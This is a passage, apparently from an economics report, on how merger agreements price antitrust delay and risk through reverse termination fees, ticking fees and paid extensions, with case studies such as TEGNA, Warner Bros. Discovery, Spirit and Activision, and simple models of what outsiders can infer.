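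3. The agency decides whether to sue. If it does, a court blocks or allows the merger.

The agency never wins against a harmless merger. Against a harmful one, its chance of winning falls as the buyer spends more on the case, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. If the court blocks the merger, the buyer pays the fee.

A harmless buyer can promise any fee at no cost, since it always wins. A harmful buyer has to weigh the fee against the risk of exposing itself by leaving it out. Suppose such a buyer would gain $400 million from closing, legal costs are fixed at $20 million, and the price is the same either way. The warning sign appears in 60% of harmful mergers, the agency sues when it sees one, and it wins 70% of those cases. If the buyer copies harmless buyers and offers a fee of b, it loses the deal 42% of the time, and its expected gain in millions is

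0.58 × 400 − 0.42 × b − 0.6 × 20 = 220 − 0.42b

If a buyer with a harmful merger offers no fee, the agency infers that the merger is harmful and always sues, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.3 × 400 − 20, or $100 million. Offering the fee gives the same expected gain when the fee, b, is about $286 million. Every buyer offers a fee smaller than that, so the agency learns nothing from the offer. If the fee is larger, some buyers with harmful mergers don't offer it, and the agency can then tell that their mergers are harmful.

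If only harmless buyers offered a large fee, the agency would stop suing anyone who offered one, and harmful buyers would then offer one too. In the model's equilibrium, harmful buyers sometimes offer the fee, and the agency still sues over some of the deals that include it.

The trouble starts when the buyer can choose how much to spend in court. Write G for its gain from closing, s for its legal spending and w(s) for the agency's chance of winning. The buyer chooses s to maximise

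(1 − w(s)) × G − w(s) × b − s

and keeps spending until another dollar on lawyers improves its expected result by only a dollar, which happens where −w′(s) × (G + b) = 1. The stakes in court are G + b, so a larger fee leads to more spending. With G at $400 million and no fee, each percentage point on the odds of winning is worth $4 million to the buyer. With a $300 million fee it is worth $7 million.

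The agency takes this into account before it sues. Let q be its estimate that the merger is harmful, L the harm to the public, k its own legal costs, s₀ a harmless buyer's legal spending, and z the weight it gives to the firms' legal costs. It sues only if

q × (w(s) × L − z × s) − (1 − q) × z × s₀ − k ≥ 0

A larger fee raises s and lowers w(s), and both changes make a lawsuit less attractive to the agency. If the fee is large enough, the agency may never sue, and both harmful and harmless buyers will offer that fee, which is the worst outcome for the agency in the model.

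Choi and Wickelgren conclude that the best fee from the agency's point of view is either zero or the smallest one that makes some harmful buyers drop out. Zero is better when the harm is small and the warning sign already catches nearly every harmful merger. The positive fee is better when the harm is large and the sign rarely appears in harmless mergers. Firms on their own choose larger fees than this because a larger fee reduces the chance of a lawsuit.

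In their later summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they add that the signal works better when the buyer pays in shares than in cash. When they allow for settlements, they find that a complete ban on fees is never the best policy if the agency can commit to suing whenever a buyer rejects its terms, though limiting the size of the fees still helps.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the buyer alone proposes the fee. A worried target often demands one, and Weinstein argues that an agency may then see a large fee as a warning. In Tucker and Yingling's sample, 61% of the deals with fees received second requests, compared with 3.6% of all notified deals in the period. Targets ask for fees mainly in deals that already look risky, so this gap does not refute the model. The lower fees in challenged deals fit the model's prediction that lawsuits become less likely as the fee rises, but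 they fit the incentive account equally well.

Weinstein quotes a Justice Department section chief and an FTC official who said in 2015 that their staff look at the fees but do not give this signal much weight. The department had already sued to stop AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile, despite a fee more than twice the usual share of the price.

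## What do buyers pay when approval takes longer than expected?

Buyers usually pay nothing extra. Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm, noted in 2013 that nearly all cash mergers have a fixed price, which the buyer pays at closing no matter how long that takes. Some targets bargain for more, and the buyer may agree to a ticking fee, pay part of the price early, or give something in return for a later outside date.

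### How a ticking fee works

Buyers pay nothing for delay until a start date set in the contract. In Australian takeovers, this date has fallen four to ten months after the announcement, according to *Tick Tock*, a guide to these fees by the law firm Ashurst. Other contracts tie the start to an extension of the outside date. When Thermo Fisher bought Life Technologies, another supplier of laboratory equipment, the fee was to start only if the companies extended that date because they still lacked antitrust clearance.

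The daily amount may increase after the fee starts. In Zurich's agreement to buy ClearView Wealth, an Australian life insurer, the fee starts about seven months after signing and rises by half at about ten months.

Some contracts cap the total a buyer pays for delay. When Kiwa bought Intega in 2021, Intega could pay its shareholders a special dividend of about A$2.3 million if the deal had not closed after roughly four months. The dividend grew by the same amount each month up to A$13.7 million, after which further delay cost Kiwa nothing more under this term.

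The fee can also pause. In the Thermo Fisher agreement, it did not accrue while the seller was causing or contributing to the delay. Otherwise a target could earn money by answering a second request slowly.

Shareholders receive the fee with the rest of the price, so they get none of it if the deal fails. They also get none if the deal closes before the fee starts. Saint-Gobain's purchase of CSR, an Australian maker of building products, took effect in June 2024, a week before its fee would have started. Brookfield and EIG agreed in 2023 to pay a daily fee as part of their purchase of Origin Energy, but they never completed the purchase.

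Buyers have another reason to resist these fees. Jenkins (2022), in *Antitrust*, reports a warning from the law firm Paul Hastings that a rival bidder may take a ticking fee as a sign that the companies expect serious trouble with regulators, and make a safer offer. Ashurst instead sees a rising fee as a sign that the buyer is confident of closing before it applies. Either reading can be right, and the fee's start date is probably a better guide to which one applies than the fact that there is a fee.

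### Standard General and TEGNA

On 22 February 2022 the hedge fund Standard General agreed to buy TEGNA, which owns local television stations, for $24.00 a share, or about $5.4 billion. TEGNA announced a ticking fee that would start nine months after signing. The table shows each fee rate as a share of the price, next to the Federal Reserve's target for short-term interest rates when that fee rate was due to begin.

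| Months after signing | Fee per share, per month | Share of price per month | Share of price per year | Federal Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | $0.05 | 0.21% | 2.5% | 3.75–4% |
| 12 to 13 | $0.075 | 0.31% | 3.75% | 4.5–4.75% |
| 13 to 14 | $0.10 | 0.42% | 5% | 4.75–5% |
| 14 to 15 | $0.125 | 0.52% | 6.25% | 4.75–5% |

When the companies signed, the Federal Reserve's target was still 0–0.25%, so even the fee's lowest rate was far above what cash earned. Investors already expected interest rates to rise, but few expected nearly 4% by November. By the time the fee was due to start, a shareholder would have earned more from cash than from the fee. The fee did not match interest rates until the fourteenth month, and it exceeded them in the fifteenth.

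Even the full fee was modest because the buyer owed nothing for the first nine months. Closing on the last day of month fifteen would have added $0.45 a share, or 1.9% of the price, which is 1.5% a year over the whole wait.

These are roughly the rates a shareholder might ask for the use of $24. The fee looks like interest, and a buyer can pay interest for a late closing without being worse off. Standard General did not have to pay or borrow $5.4 billion while it waited. At 5% a year, a month's use of that money is worth $22.5 million, exactly what the fee would have cost in the fourteenth month. TEGNA's profits during the wait would also stay in the company, which Standard General was buying at a fixed price.

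By waiting, Standard General lost the chance to run the stations and to cut their costs or charge more for their programmes. The interest calculation leaves out these losses, so the shareholders' claim would have been the same whether Standard General's plans for TEGNA were worth $5 million a month or $50 million.

The rising rate is harder to explain as interest, since nobody expected interest rates to more than double between November and May. The increase was probably meant to hurry the buyer. Ashurst similarly describes the increase in ClearView's fee as mainly an incentive and too small to compensate shareholders fully.

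Standard General paid no ticking fee because the deal never closed. The Federal Communications Commission, which must approve transfers of broadcast licences, sent the deal to a hearing, and TEGNA ended the agreement in May 2023. According to MLex's *Tegna terminates Standard General merger agreement*, Standard General owed TEGNA a $136 million termination fee. The ticking fee would have been about $100 million if the deal had closed at the end of month fifteen.

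The wait does not seem to have damaged TEGNA's business much. TEGNA (2023) reported record revenue and profit for 2022, despite the uncertainty around the merger. This is management's own account, and 2022 was an election year, when local stations sell a lot of political advertising. But TEGNA's shareholders lost the price they had agreed to, and a later agreement to sell the company to the broadcaster Nexstar set a price of $22.00 a share.

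### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

Paramount Skydance used a ticking fee to win a bidding contest for Warner Bros. Discovery, whose studios and streaming business Netflix had agreed to buy. In February 2026, Paramount (2026) offered Warner shareholders an extra $0.00277778 a share for every day after 31 December 2026. Fortune (2026) put this at $650 million a quarter.

The final agreement, signed on 27 February, kept the daily rate and moved the start date three months earlier. Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) told its shareholders that they would receive $31.00 a share, plus the daily amount for each day after 30 September. The earlier start could add up to about $640 million to what Paramount paid, and Paramount would owe the full amount if the deal closed after the end of the year.

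With about 2.51 billion shares outstanding, the fee came to just under $7 million a day, or $209 million for a 30-day month. That is 0.27% of the price a month and 3.2% a year, slightly below the 3.5–3.75% target range the Federal Reserve set in December 2025. The contract also limited the fee to $0.25 a share in any 90 days, but this had almost no effect beyond rounding, because 90 days at the daily rate already come to $0.25. The outside date limited the total.

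In July 2026 Paramount agreed to delay closing its merger with Warner Bros. until as late as June 2027 (CBS News, *Paramount to delay Warner Bros. merger until as late as June 2027*). By 14 August it had every regulatory approval it needed, and the only remaining obstacle was a lawsuit by twelve state attorneys general. Closing at the end of June 2027 would have added about $0.76 to the price of each share, or $1.9 billion in total.

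Paramount (2026) complained in August that waiting more than eight months for a trial would impose "penalty fees, litigation expenses and business disruption". The penalty fees are presumably the ticking fee. If so, Paramount considered the fee only part of the cost of delay, though it was also trying to persuade the states to settle and had reason to make the total sound large.

Manfredi (2026) reported in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes* that the deal closed on 6 October, the day of the report. By the formula, Paramount owed six days of ticking fee, which adds less than two cents to the price of each share, or about $42 million in total. Hindustan Times' *Paramount completes $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros Discovery in Hollywood mega-merger* valued the share purchase at $81 billion.

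Paramount would have owed $7 billion if the deal had failed, an amount equal to about two years and nine months of ticking fees.

### JetBlue and Spirit

JetBlue agreed to pay Spirit Airlines' shareholders 10 cents a share each month from January 2023 until its purchase of Spirit closed or the deal ended. These payments look much like a ticking fee, and Fortune (2022) described them as compensation for any delay in winning approval. JetBlue had outbid Frontier for Spirit in July 2022 at $33.50 a share, or $3.8 billion, so the payments equal 0.30% of the price a month, or 3.6% a year.

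Most of that money was an advance on the price. Under the terms in Spirit Airlines' *Preliminary Proxy Statement* (2022), JetBlue would pay $2.50 a share once shareholders approved the deal, then the monthly 10 cents. It would deduct the $2.50 and the first $1.15 of the monthly payments from the final price, so delay would raise the total price only if the deal took long enough to close for the monthly payments to exceed $1.15 a share.

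- If it closed at the end of June 2023, shareholders would have received $3.10 early and $30.40 at closing, which comes to the same $33.50.
- If it closed in January 2024, after twelve monthly payments, they would have received $33.55.
- If it closed on the outside date in July 2024, after eighteen monthly payments, they would have received $34.15.

For most of 2023, a month of delay cost JetBlue only the interest on money it had paid early. From the start of 2024, each month added 10 cents per share to the price. The Federal Reserve's target interest rate was then 5.25–5.5%. A two-year wait would have raised the price by 1.9%.

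Spirit's shareholders kept these payments even if the deal failed, unlike a ticking fee, which is paid only at closing. If the deal failed for antitrust reasons, JetBlue owed Spirit $70 million and the shareholders $400 million minus whatever it had already paid them. The monthly payments therefore counted as advances on the reverse termination fee. The $2.50 and the first $1.15 of monthly payments together came to about $400 million, so only monthly payments beyond that added to JetBlue's total cost if regulators blocked the deal.

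A federal judge blocked JetBlue's merger with Spirit in January 2024, and the companies ended the agreement that March. JetBlue had by then paid Spirit's shareholders about $425 million, and it paid Spirit another $69 million. Only about $25 million of the nearly $500 million total depended on how long the case took. JetBlue would have owed the rest even if a court had blocked the deal a year earlier.

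Spirit Airlines did not recover. It told Nevada officials in a 2026 layoff notice that it had failed to raise the money it needed during bankruptcy proceedings.

### Paying for a later outside date

Microsoft's $68.7 billion agreement to buy the video game publisher Activision Blizzard, at $95 a share, had an outside date of 18 July 2023. A US court had just refused to stop the deal, but Britain's competition authority had blocked it in April. On 19 July the companies announced a new outside date of 18 October. In return, the reverse termination fee would rise from $3 billion to $3.5 billion if the agreement ended after 29 August and to $4.5 billion if it ended after 15 September.

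The $1.5 billion increase over three months works out to $500 million a month, or 0.73% of the price. But Microsoft would owe this money only if the deal failed. If the companies put the chance of failure at 10%, the expected cost of the increase to Microsoft was $150 million, or $50 million a month. At 30%, it was $150 million a month. Outsiders don't know what odds the companies assumed. The deal closed on 13 October, and Microsoft paid none of the fee.

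As part of the extension, Microsoft also let Activision pay its shareholders a dividend of $0.99 a share, whether or not the deal closed, without reducing the purchase price. Activision's cash would have belonged to Microsoft after closing, so the dividend cost Microsoft roughly $780 million, or $260 million for each month of the extension. Kirkland & Ellis call such payments "ticking dividends" because each one paid before closing leaves the buyer with less. But Activision had paid $0.47 the previous year, so part of the $0.99 may have been its regular annual dividend.

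In a smaller deal, the drug maker Akorn agreed in 2013 to buy Hi-Tech Pharmacal for about $640 million. If Akorn used its option to extend the outside date by a month to pursue antitrust clearance, its reverse termination fee would rise from $41 million to $48 million. The extra $7 million was 1.1% of the purchase price, but again Akorn would owe it only if the deal failed.

Tesoro bought BP's refining business in southern California in a 2012 deal worth roughly $2.5 billion including oil stocks. Once BP had finished answering any second request, Tesoro had to deposit $330,000 a day until the deposits reached $50 million, which would take about five months. The deposits counted towards the price if the deal closed, and BP kept them if it failed on antitrust grounds. The arrangement resembles JetBlue's, except that BP could not keep the money if the deal failed for some other reason.

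### Illumina's payments to Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer, for $8 billion. It also agreed to pay Grail $35 million a month until the deal closed or was called off. That was 5.25% of the price a year, when the Federal Reserve's target interest rate was 0–0.25%. Illumina paid until August 2021, when it completed the purchase without waiting for the European Commission's decision.

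Interest on the purchase price can't explain a rate that high. The money also went to Grail itself, while a ticking fee goes to shareholders. Grail had little revenue and an expensive research programme, and it had been about to raise money by selling shares to the public. Illumina was most likely covering Grail's running costs while the agreement kept Grail from seeking other funding. Of the payments described here, this one comes closest to paying for what a target actually needs during the wait.

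Even so, the $35 million is probably a poor measure of Illumina's own loss. A buyer that expected to own Grail would want it to keep working on its test, and Illumina would recover much of the money by owning a more valuable company.

### What lenders charge

*Heightened Antitrust Scrutiny and its Impact on Debt Financing Costs and Commitments* (Colao, Kohli and colleagues, 2023), by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, describes the fee lenders charge to keep an acquisition loan available, also called a ticking fee. Lenders usually charge nothing for about the first four months. They may then charge half of the loan's interest margin, the part of the interest rate above the market benchmark, and the full margin after six months. Some lenders have started charging after 35 days.

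JetBlue (2022) arranged a loan of up to $3.5 billion for the Spirit deal. If a loan of that size had a 3% margin, a fee of half the margin from the fifth month and the full margin from the seventh would cost the buyer about $4.4 million a month, rising to $8.8 million. Often the buyer owes no fee if the deal fails, though some lenders ask for payment either way.

Lenders may also reserve the right to raise the interest rate on the loan itself if closing is late. In one arrangement that Colao and colleagues describe, the rate can rise by half a percentage point if the deal has not closed within 120 days and by another half point after 150. On $3.5 billion, the two increases together would add $35 million a year in interest for as long as the loan lasted, possibly years after approval.

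Lenders' fees, unlike ticking fees, are a true cost of delay to the buyer, because the lenders keep them and the buyer gets nothing from the longer wait. But they cover only the cost of keeping the financing available, so they would be the same whether the merger saved the buyer $10 million or $100 million a month.

### Monthly rates compared

The table shows the merger payments per month. For Microsoft and Akorn, the amounts are their higher fees spread over the months of the extension. Each buyer would have owed its fee only if its deal failed.

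| Deal | Instrument | Amount per month | Share of price per month | Who is compensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard General–TEGNA | Ticking fee | $11 million, rising to $28 million | 0.21%, rising to 0.52% | Target's shareholders, if the deal closes |
| Paramount–Warner Bros. Discovery | Ticking fee | $209 million | 0.27% | Target's shareholders, if the deal closes |
| JetBlue–Spirit | Monthly advance, mostly deducted from the price | $11 million | 0.30% | Target's shareholders, whether or not the deal closes |
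| Microsoft–Activision | Higher reverse termination fee | $500 million | 0.73% | Target, if the deal fails |
| Microsoft–Activision | Permitted dividend | $260 million | 0.35% | Target's shareholders, whether or not the deal closes |
| Akorn–Hi-Tech | Higher reverse termination fee | $7 million | 1.1% | Target, if the deal fails |
| Tesoro–BP | Daily deposit, deducted from the price | $10 million | 0.4% | Seller, if the deal fails on antitrust grounds |
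| Illumina–Grail | Monthly cash payment | $35 million | 0.44% | Target, whether or not the deal closes |

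## Can the monthly cost of delay be calculated from these terms?

An outsider cannot calculate a single figure for either firm's monthly cost of delay from the terms of a merger agreement. The terms can be used to set limits on that cost, but most of those limits are loose. A small model of each firm's choices shows what cannot be determined from the terms.

### The target's choice at signing

A target that signs a merger agreement gives up a year or so of independence for a chance at a good price. Six quantities decide whether that is worth doing:

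- q is the target's estimate of the chance that approval comes.
- Π (the Greek capital pi) is its premium, meaning what its shareholders gain over staying independent if the deal closes.
- F is the reverse termination fee.
- L is what the target loses if the deal fails.
- c is its monthly cost of waiting, which it bears however the review ends.
- T is the number of months it expects to wait.

The target signs if

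q × Π + (1 − q) × (F − L) − c × T ≥ 0

Solving for the fee gives

F ≥ L + (c × T − q × Π) / (1 − q)

The right-hand side is the smallest fee the target would accept. Suppose q is 50%, Π is $300 million and T is 12 months. If waiting costs the target $10 million a month and failure costs it $200 million, the smallest fee is 200 + (120 − 150) / 0.5, or $140 million. If waiting costs nothing and failure costs $440 million, the smallest fee is 440 + (0 − 150) / 0.5, which is also $140 million.

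Any other pair with L + 24c = 440 fits the same fee. Economists call this an identification problem, because the evidence fits several explanations and more careful arithmetic can't show which is right. The example is also easier than a real case, in which an outsider would have to guess q and would not know whether the target had bargained for more than its minimum.

There is some reason to prefer the pairs with a low c. Collins (2024) argues in *Unit 7. Allocating Antitrust Risk in Merger Agreements* that delay in an all-cash deal costs the seller only the time value of money, unless it changes the odds of closing. The target may lose staff and customers while it waits, but if the deal closes at a fixed price, the buyer inherits the damage. The target's shareholders bear that damage only if the deal fails, so it belongs in L. At a price of $1.5 billion and an interest rate of 4%, delay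 would cost the shareholders about $5 million a month, and L would then have to be $320 million. On this reading, the fee reflects the loss from refusal much more than the cost of delay.

Delay can also lower the odds, if the outside date passes or the buyer loses its financing. In the $5 million example, each percentage point off the chance of approval costs the target 1% of Π + L − F, or $4.8 million. A month that lowers the odds by one point therefore costs the target nearly twice as much as the interest alone, and an outsider would have trouble deciding whether to count the additional $4.8 million as a cost of delay or of risk.

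Weinstein's view that the fee predicts the target's competitive losses during review has the same problem. Even if the fee equals all the target's losses, L + c × T, a $140 million fee and a twelve-month wait give one equation with two unknowns, L and c. The target may also settle for less than its losses. For example, if c is $10 million and L is $200 million, a failed deal costs the target $320 million in all, but it may accept a $140 million fee because it has an even chance of receiving the premium.

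A fee that rises with time gives an outsider more information about the cost of delay. Collins lists the original terms of Microsoft's purchase of Activision, which set the fee at $2 billion if the deal ended within a year of signing, $2.5 billion in the next three months, and $3 billion after that. For the last increase to compensate the target for three more months of waiting, (1 − q) × $500 million must cover 3 × c, where q is the chance of approval and c is the monthly cost of delay. This gives about $33 million a month if q is 80% and about $8 million if it is 95%. Both figures are probably too high, since part of the increase may cover a growing loss from failure, and part may be meant to hurry the buyer.

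### The buyer's choice at the outside date

Suppose the outside date has arrived without approval. The buyer owes the fee F whether it terminates today or waits and the deal fails later. This case is realistic because the outside date is the more common trigger for the fee.

Let S be the buyer's gain from closing, τ (the Greek letter tau) the number of extra months it would have to wait, and c now its own monthly cost. Leaving costs F. Waiting brings S with probability q, costs F otherwise, and costs c × τ either way. The buyer waits if

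q × S − (1 − q) × F − c × τ ≥ −F

which simplifies to

q × (S + F) ≥ c × τ

With q at 60%, S at $500 million, F at $250 million and τ at three months, the left-hand side is $450 million. If the buyer waits, delay costs it at most $150 million a month, and if it leaves, further delay would have cost it more than that.

Each decision limits the monthly cost of delay, c, on one side only. A buyer will wait whether it loses $5 million a month or $140 million. A buyer that gains from the wait, as Weinstein suggests AT&T did, has a negative c and would wait whatever the fee.

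The fee also changes how long the buyer waits. A buyer that loses $100 million a month, with the same odds and the same gain from closing, would wait up to three months without a fee, four and a half with a $250 million fee, and six with a $500 million fee. An outsider who estimated the monthly cost of delay from the length of the wait alone would wrongly conclude that it was half as high with the $500 million fee as with no fee.

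The target faces a similar choice on the outside date, but the fee works on it in the opposite direction. With c again standing for the target's monthly cost, it stays if

q × (Π + L − F) ≥ c × τ

so a larger fee makes it readier to leave. General Electric left its $3.3 billion sale of its appliance business to Electrolux in December 2015. According to Burke and Fedele (2016), in *Think Again*, GE ended the agreement at its earliest opportunity, just before the end of the trial, and claimed a fee of $175 million. Five weeks later it agreed to sell the same business to Haier for $5.4 billion.

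GE's L was negative, since the failed deal left it $2.1 billion better off before counting the fee. If GE expected even a small part of that gain, it would have left even if waiting had cost it nothing. Its departure is therefore no evidence of what a month's delay cost. *How Deals Die* (Lin and Ricks, 2026) makes the general point that a broken deal can leave one or even both firms better off.

### What an outsider can learn from each term

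The **outside date** gives an upper limit. At signing, the buyer also needs its side to come out positive, so that q × S − (1 − q) × F, less its own monthly cost times T, is at least zero. If the two firms agree on the odds, adding this to the target's inequality makes the fee cancel, since one firm pays it and the other receives it. With C as the two firms' monthly costs together, what remains is

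q × (Π + S) − (1 − q) × L ≥ C × T

C can be at most $25 million a month if the chance is 50%, the gains are $300 million and $500 million, L is $200 million and the wait is twelve months. T is the wait the firms expect, which is usually shorter than the wait they allow for. An outsider who used an eighteen-month outside date as T would get a limit of about $17 million, which is too low if the firms expected to wait twelve months.

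A ticking fee mostly reflects the time value of the target shareholders' money. The buyer pays it only if the deal closes, so a target that loses $5 million a month to delay and has a 50% chance of approval would need a fee of $10 million a month to break even on average.

A paid extension comes closest to showing the monthly cost of delay. Suppose the target's business has improved during the review, so that on the outside date its premium is down to $150 million and failure would cost it only $50 million. The fee is $140 million and the chance of approval is 60%. Before the cost of waiting, staying for three more months is worth 0.6 × (150 + 50 − 140), or $36 million, more than leaving with the fee, so the target leaves if waiting costs it more than $12 million a month. If it would have left without payment but agrees to stay for $24 million in cash, waiting must cost it between $12 million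 and $20 million a month.

The width of that range is the payment divided by the number of months, so a small payment makes it narrow. Calculating the range still requires knowing q, Π and L. A target might also ask for money when it would have stayed without it, in which case only the upper figure holds. An extension paid for with a larger reverse termination fee, as most of Microsoft's was, is harder to interpret because the fee's value to the target depends on the chance that the deal fails.

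| Term | What an outsider can learn about delay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Paid extension | A range for the target's monthly cost, late in the review | The target may have been willing to stay for nothing |
| Ticking fee | Roughly the target shareholders' time value of money | It leaves out the buyer's cost |
| Outside date | An upper limit on the two firms' combined monthly cost | Firms expect to wait less time than they allow |
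| Reverse termination fee | Very little, since it mostly reflects the cost and risk of refusal | Many combinations of c and L fit the same fee |

### Terms traded against each other

The calculations so far take the other terms as given, but firms negotiate all the terms together. Coates, Palia and Wu (2017), in *Reverse Termination Fees in M&A*, point out that a target offered too small a fee may ask for a higher deal price. Kroger's agreement to buy Albertsons, another supermarket chain, combined a two-year outside date, a $600 million fee and a promise to sell up to 650 stores, according to Collins. If Kroger had promised to sell more stores, Albertsons might have accepted a smaller fee, without any change in what a month of delay cost either company.

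Sellers can also accept a lower price for better odds of closing. In March 2023 the directors of Qualtrics, a software company, chose an offer of $18.15 a share from the investment firm Silver Lake over one of $21 from its rival Thoma Bravo. According to Lin and Ricks, they did so because they expected antitrust regulators to look harder at Thoma Bravo.

Suppose that Silver Lake was certain to close, and that Qualtrics would have been worth $12 a share after a failed deal (an invented figure). The two offers are then equal if Thoma Bravo's chance of approval was 68% and the longer review would have cost shareholders nothing, or if its chance was 70% and the review would have cost them 15 cents a share. The directors' choice is consistent with either case.

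The best approach is to compare many agreements, recording all the terms of each. Cain, Davidoff and Macias (2009) did something like this for 184 private-equity buyouts, recording the size of each reverse termination fee and the target's right to sue the buyer for breach. Wilson Sonsini's *Antitrust Risk Shifting Provisions* similarly treats promises of effort, divestiture and litigation, the fees and the termination date as one set of terms. With enough deals, a researcher could hold most terms fixed and estimate how much the fee rises with the expected wait.

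The monthly cost of delay could be calculated from these terms only if some deals had long waits for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as a foreign regulator that is slow but likely to approve. Usually the deals that expect the longest reviews are also the most likely to fail, so a larger fee could reflect either the longer wait or the higher risk.

*Why Are Bidder Termination Provisions Included in Takeovers?* (Chen, Mahmudi and colleagues, 2021) analyzes theoretically which fee gives the buyer and target the largest joint gain. A fee lets the buyer leave if the target becomes worth less to it than on its own, which benefits the two firms together. The buyer may also leave when the target is still worth more under its ownership, which destroys value. This trade-off can explain why only some deals have a fee and why fees differ. But the trade-off depends on how the target's value changes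 after signing, which is different from what a month's delay costs.

### Fees with other purposes

Practitioners disagree about whether the fee is mainly insurance for the seller or an incentive for the buyer. Burke and Fedele, both antitrust lawyers, say its primary purpose is to compensate the seller. Collins says that recovering the cost of a failed deal is "typically a very minor consideration." If Collins is right, the fee doesn't measure L. The fee can also signal confidence to the agency, as in Choi and Wickelgren's model.

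Some negotiators also copy the buyer's fee from an earlier deal or from the target's own fee, according to Coates and colleagues. Delaware courts discourage large target fees because these can deter rival bidders, but they apply no such limit to the buyer's fee. A buyer's fee copied from the target's therefore reflects a limit unrelated to regulatory delay.

Coates and colleagues collected 819 agreements from 2001 to 2011 and classed a reverse termination fee as inefficient if it was no larger than the target's termination fee. Buyers with such fees had lower share returns, on average, when they announced their deals. Coates and colleagues accept that an unobserved factor may explain this correlation, and many of the fees had nothing to do with antitrust. Still, the result fits the idea that some firms set the fee without much thought about the losses it should cover. A&O Shearman also found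 the antitrust fees in its 2005–2016 sample "very idiosyncratic".

Payments that fall due whether or not the deal closes, such as JetBlue's monthly advances or Activision's dividend, avoid part of this problem. They cost the buyer the same whatever the court decides, so they send the agency no signal and give the buyer no extra reason to settle. But they are rarer than reverse termination fees, and some, like JetBlue's, are advances on the price.

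### Deals that nobody signed

Firms sign merger agreements only when both sides think the deal is worth the risk. In the example above, two firms that together lost $30 million a month would not have signed, because their limit was $25 million. The firms that delay would hurt most are therefore the most likely to be missing from any set of agreements, even one as large as Lin and Ricks's 5,058 deals, so an average cost taken from signed deals will be too low for firms in general.

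At least the direction of this error is known, and rejected offers can supply some of the missing information. Burke and Fedele describe how Cypress Semiconductor competed with Uphill to buy the chip maker ISSI in 2015. ISSI's managers worried about a long antitrust review. Cypress offered to sell ISSI's static memory business if necessary, and to add 10 cents a share for every three months that approval took, up to 20 cents. ISSI chose Uphill. Cypress's offer evidently did not make up for the expected wait and the risk that regulators would refuse approval, though the two bids may have differed in other ways.

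### Misjudged odds

All these inequalities use the firms' own estimates of the odds, which could be badly wrong. Burke and Fedele quote a Comcast officer who called its proposed merger with Time Warner Cable "not that complicated a deal" for regulators. Comcast abandoned the merger in April 2015 because regulators opposed it. Electrolux seems not to have expected a long review of its GE deal, apparently because the Justice Department had cleared Whirlpool's purchase of Maytag, another appliance maker, in 2006.

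An outsider who misjudges the odds will also get the monthly cost of delay wrong. For the target that accepted a $140 million fee, the table shows the monthly cost at which that fee would be the lowest it would accept, with L fixed at $200 million.

| Target's estimate of the chance of approval | Monthly cost that fits the fee |
|---|---|
| 40% | $7 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 60% | $13 million |
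| 70% | $16 million |

The buyer's limit also changes with its estimate of its chances. If it believed at the outside date that it had an 80% chance instead of 60%, its decision to wait would show only that its cost was below $200 million a month.

An outsider can reduce this error by using what the firms said about the odds before the result was known, and working with a range of odds. Companies have to disclose some of their reasoning to shareholders. Qualtrics's filing, for example, described how its directors had discounted the Thoma Bravo offer. Odds are also easier to judge at an extension than at signing, because by then the firms know whether the agency has sued and may have heard most of the evidence. But they may never find out whether they judged correctly. Electrolux never learned whether it would have won, because GE ended their agreement before the judge could rule.

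## Do other measures of regulatory delay agree?

Researchers have also measured the effects of delay without merger agreements, using staff output, share prices and what drug companies pay for a faster review. Some of these measures can be expressed as a monthly percentage of a deal's price and compared with ticking fees, which mostly ran from 0.2% to 0.5% a month.

### Staff and sales during the interim period

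In a preliminary draft, *Takeovers and Knowledge Worker Productivity*, Danis, Gushchin and Thies (2026) studied 1,235 software developers at 554 takeover targets. They counted each developer's weekly contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for 12 weeks before and after the announcement. The comparison group worked at firms whose own takeovers came 12 to 18 months later. Output at the target firms fell by 14%. In their public summary, *When takeovers meet GitHub users productivity takes a hit* (ECGI), they estimate the loss at about $6,000 per worker over six months and add that bugs became more frequent in some of the public code.

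That is about $1,000 a month for each developer. A target that employed 500 developers and sold for $1 billion would lose $500,000 a month, or 0.05% of the price, well below a typical ticking fee. But this estimate leaves out the firm's other staff and the work developers do outside GitHub.

This loss may not grow with each extra month of review. Danis and colleagues think the main cause is fear of layoffs, which closing the deal would not end, and the developers in their sample were still less active 100 weeks after the announcement. But Cumming, Köchling and Limbach found that productivity also fell after takeover rumours that did not lead to a deal, and later recovered, so uncertainty alone seems able to reduce output. If the loss ends when the uncertainty does, a longer review should increase it.

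Some of the staff who leave during a review would have left anyway. Agrawal and Tambe (2019) found that employees of target firms start looking for other jobs more often about ten months before the deal is announced, so counting every departure as a cost of the review would overstate that cost.

Lost sales are hard to see in share prices. *How Do Investors Respond to Targets’ Interim Earnings?* reports that when a target announces surprising earnings before closing, its share price responds only in deals that later fail. In deals that close, the buyer's shares don't respond at the time either, but the earnings predict the combined firm's later returns. This fits the point that a buyer paying a fixed price inherits any damage done to the target during the wait.

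### Share prices after a second request

Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang (2018), in *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying*, studied 370 mergers between listed US companies, announced from 2008 to 2014 and each worth at least $100 million. The 62 deals with second requests took an average of 237 days from announcement to completion, compared with 98 days for deals that cleared the first review. About 19% of the deals with second requests failed, compared with 6% of the other deals.

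Around the date of a second request, the buyer's shares fell by 2.8% after adjusting for market movements. The average deal was worth 28% of the buyer's market value, so the fall was very roughly 10% of the deal's price. Spread over the extra 139 days, that is about 2% of the price a month, at least four times a typical ticking fee.

Delay probably explains only part of the fall in buyers' share prices. A second request also makes the deal more likely to fail, and the agencies may demand that the buyer sell businesses. Buyers' shares fell further when the two firms competed directly, which suggests investors were worried about such demands.

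The higher risk of failure seems to explain less. Buyers' shares had risen by only about 0.5% when the deals were announced, so a 13-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing that gain would take less than 0.1% off their value. This estimate may be too low, because investors often value a buyer less for other reasons when it announces a deal, such as the price it has agreed to pay.

Deals can also fail during a long review without a lawsuit. Firms withdrew nine of the 38 deals that received a second request but no formal challenge, compared with three of the 24 that the agencies challenged. Some firms may have tired of waiting, and others may have expected a lawsuit.

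### The risk that the target's value changes

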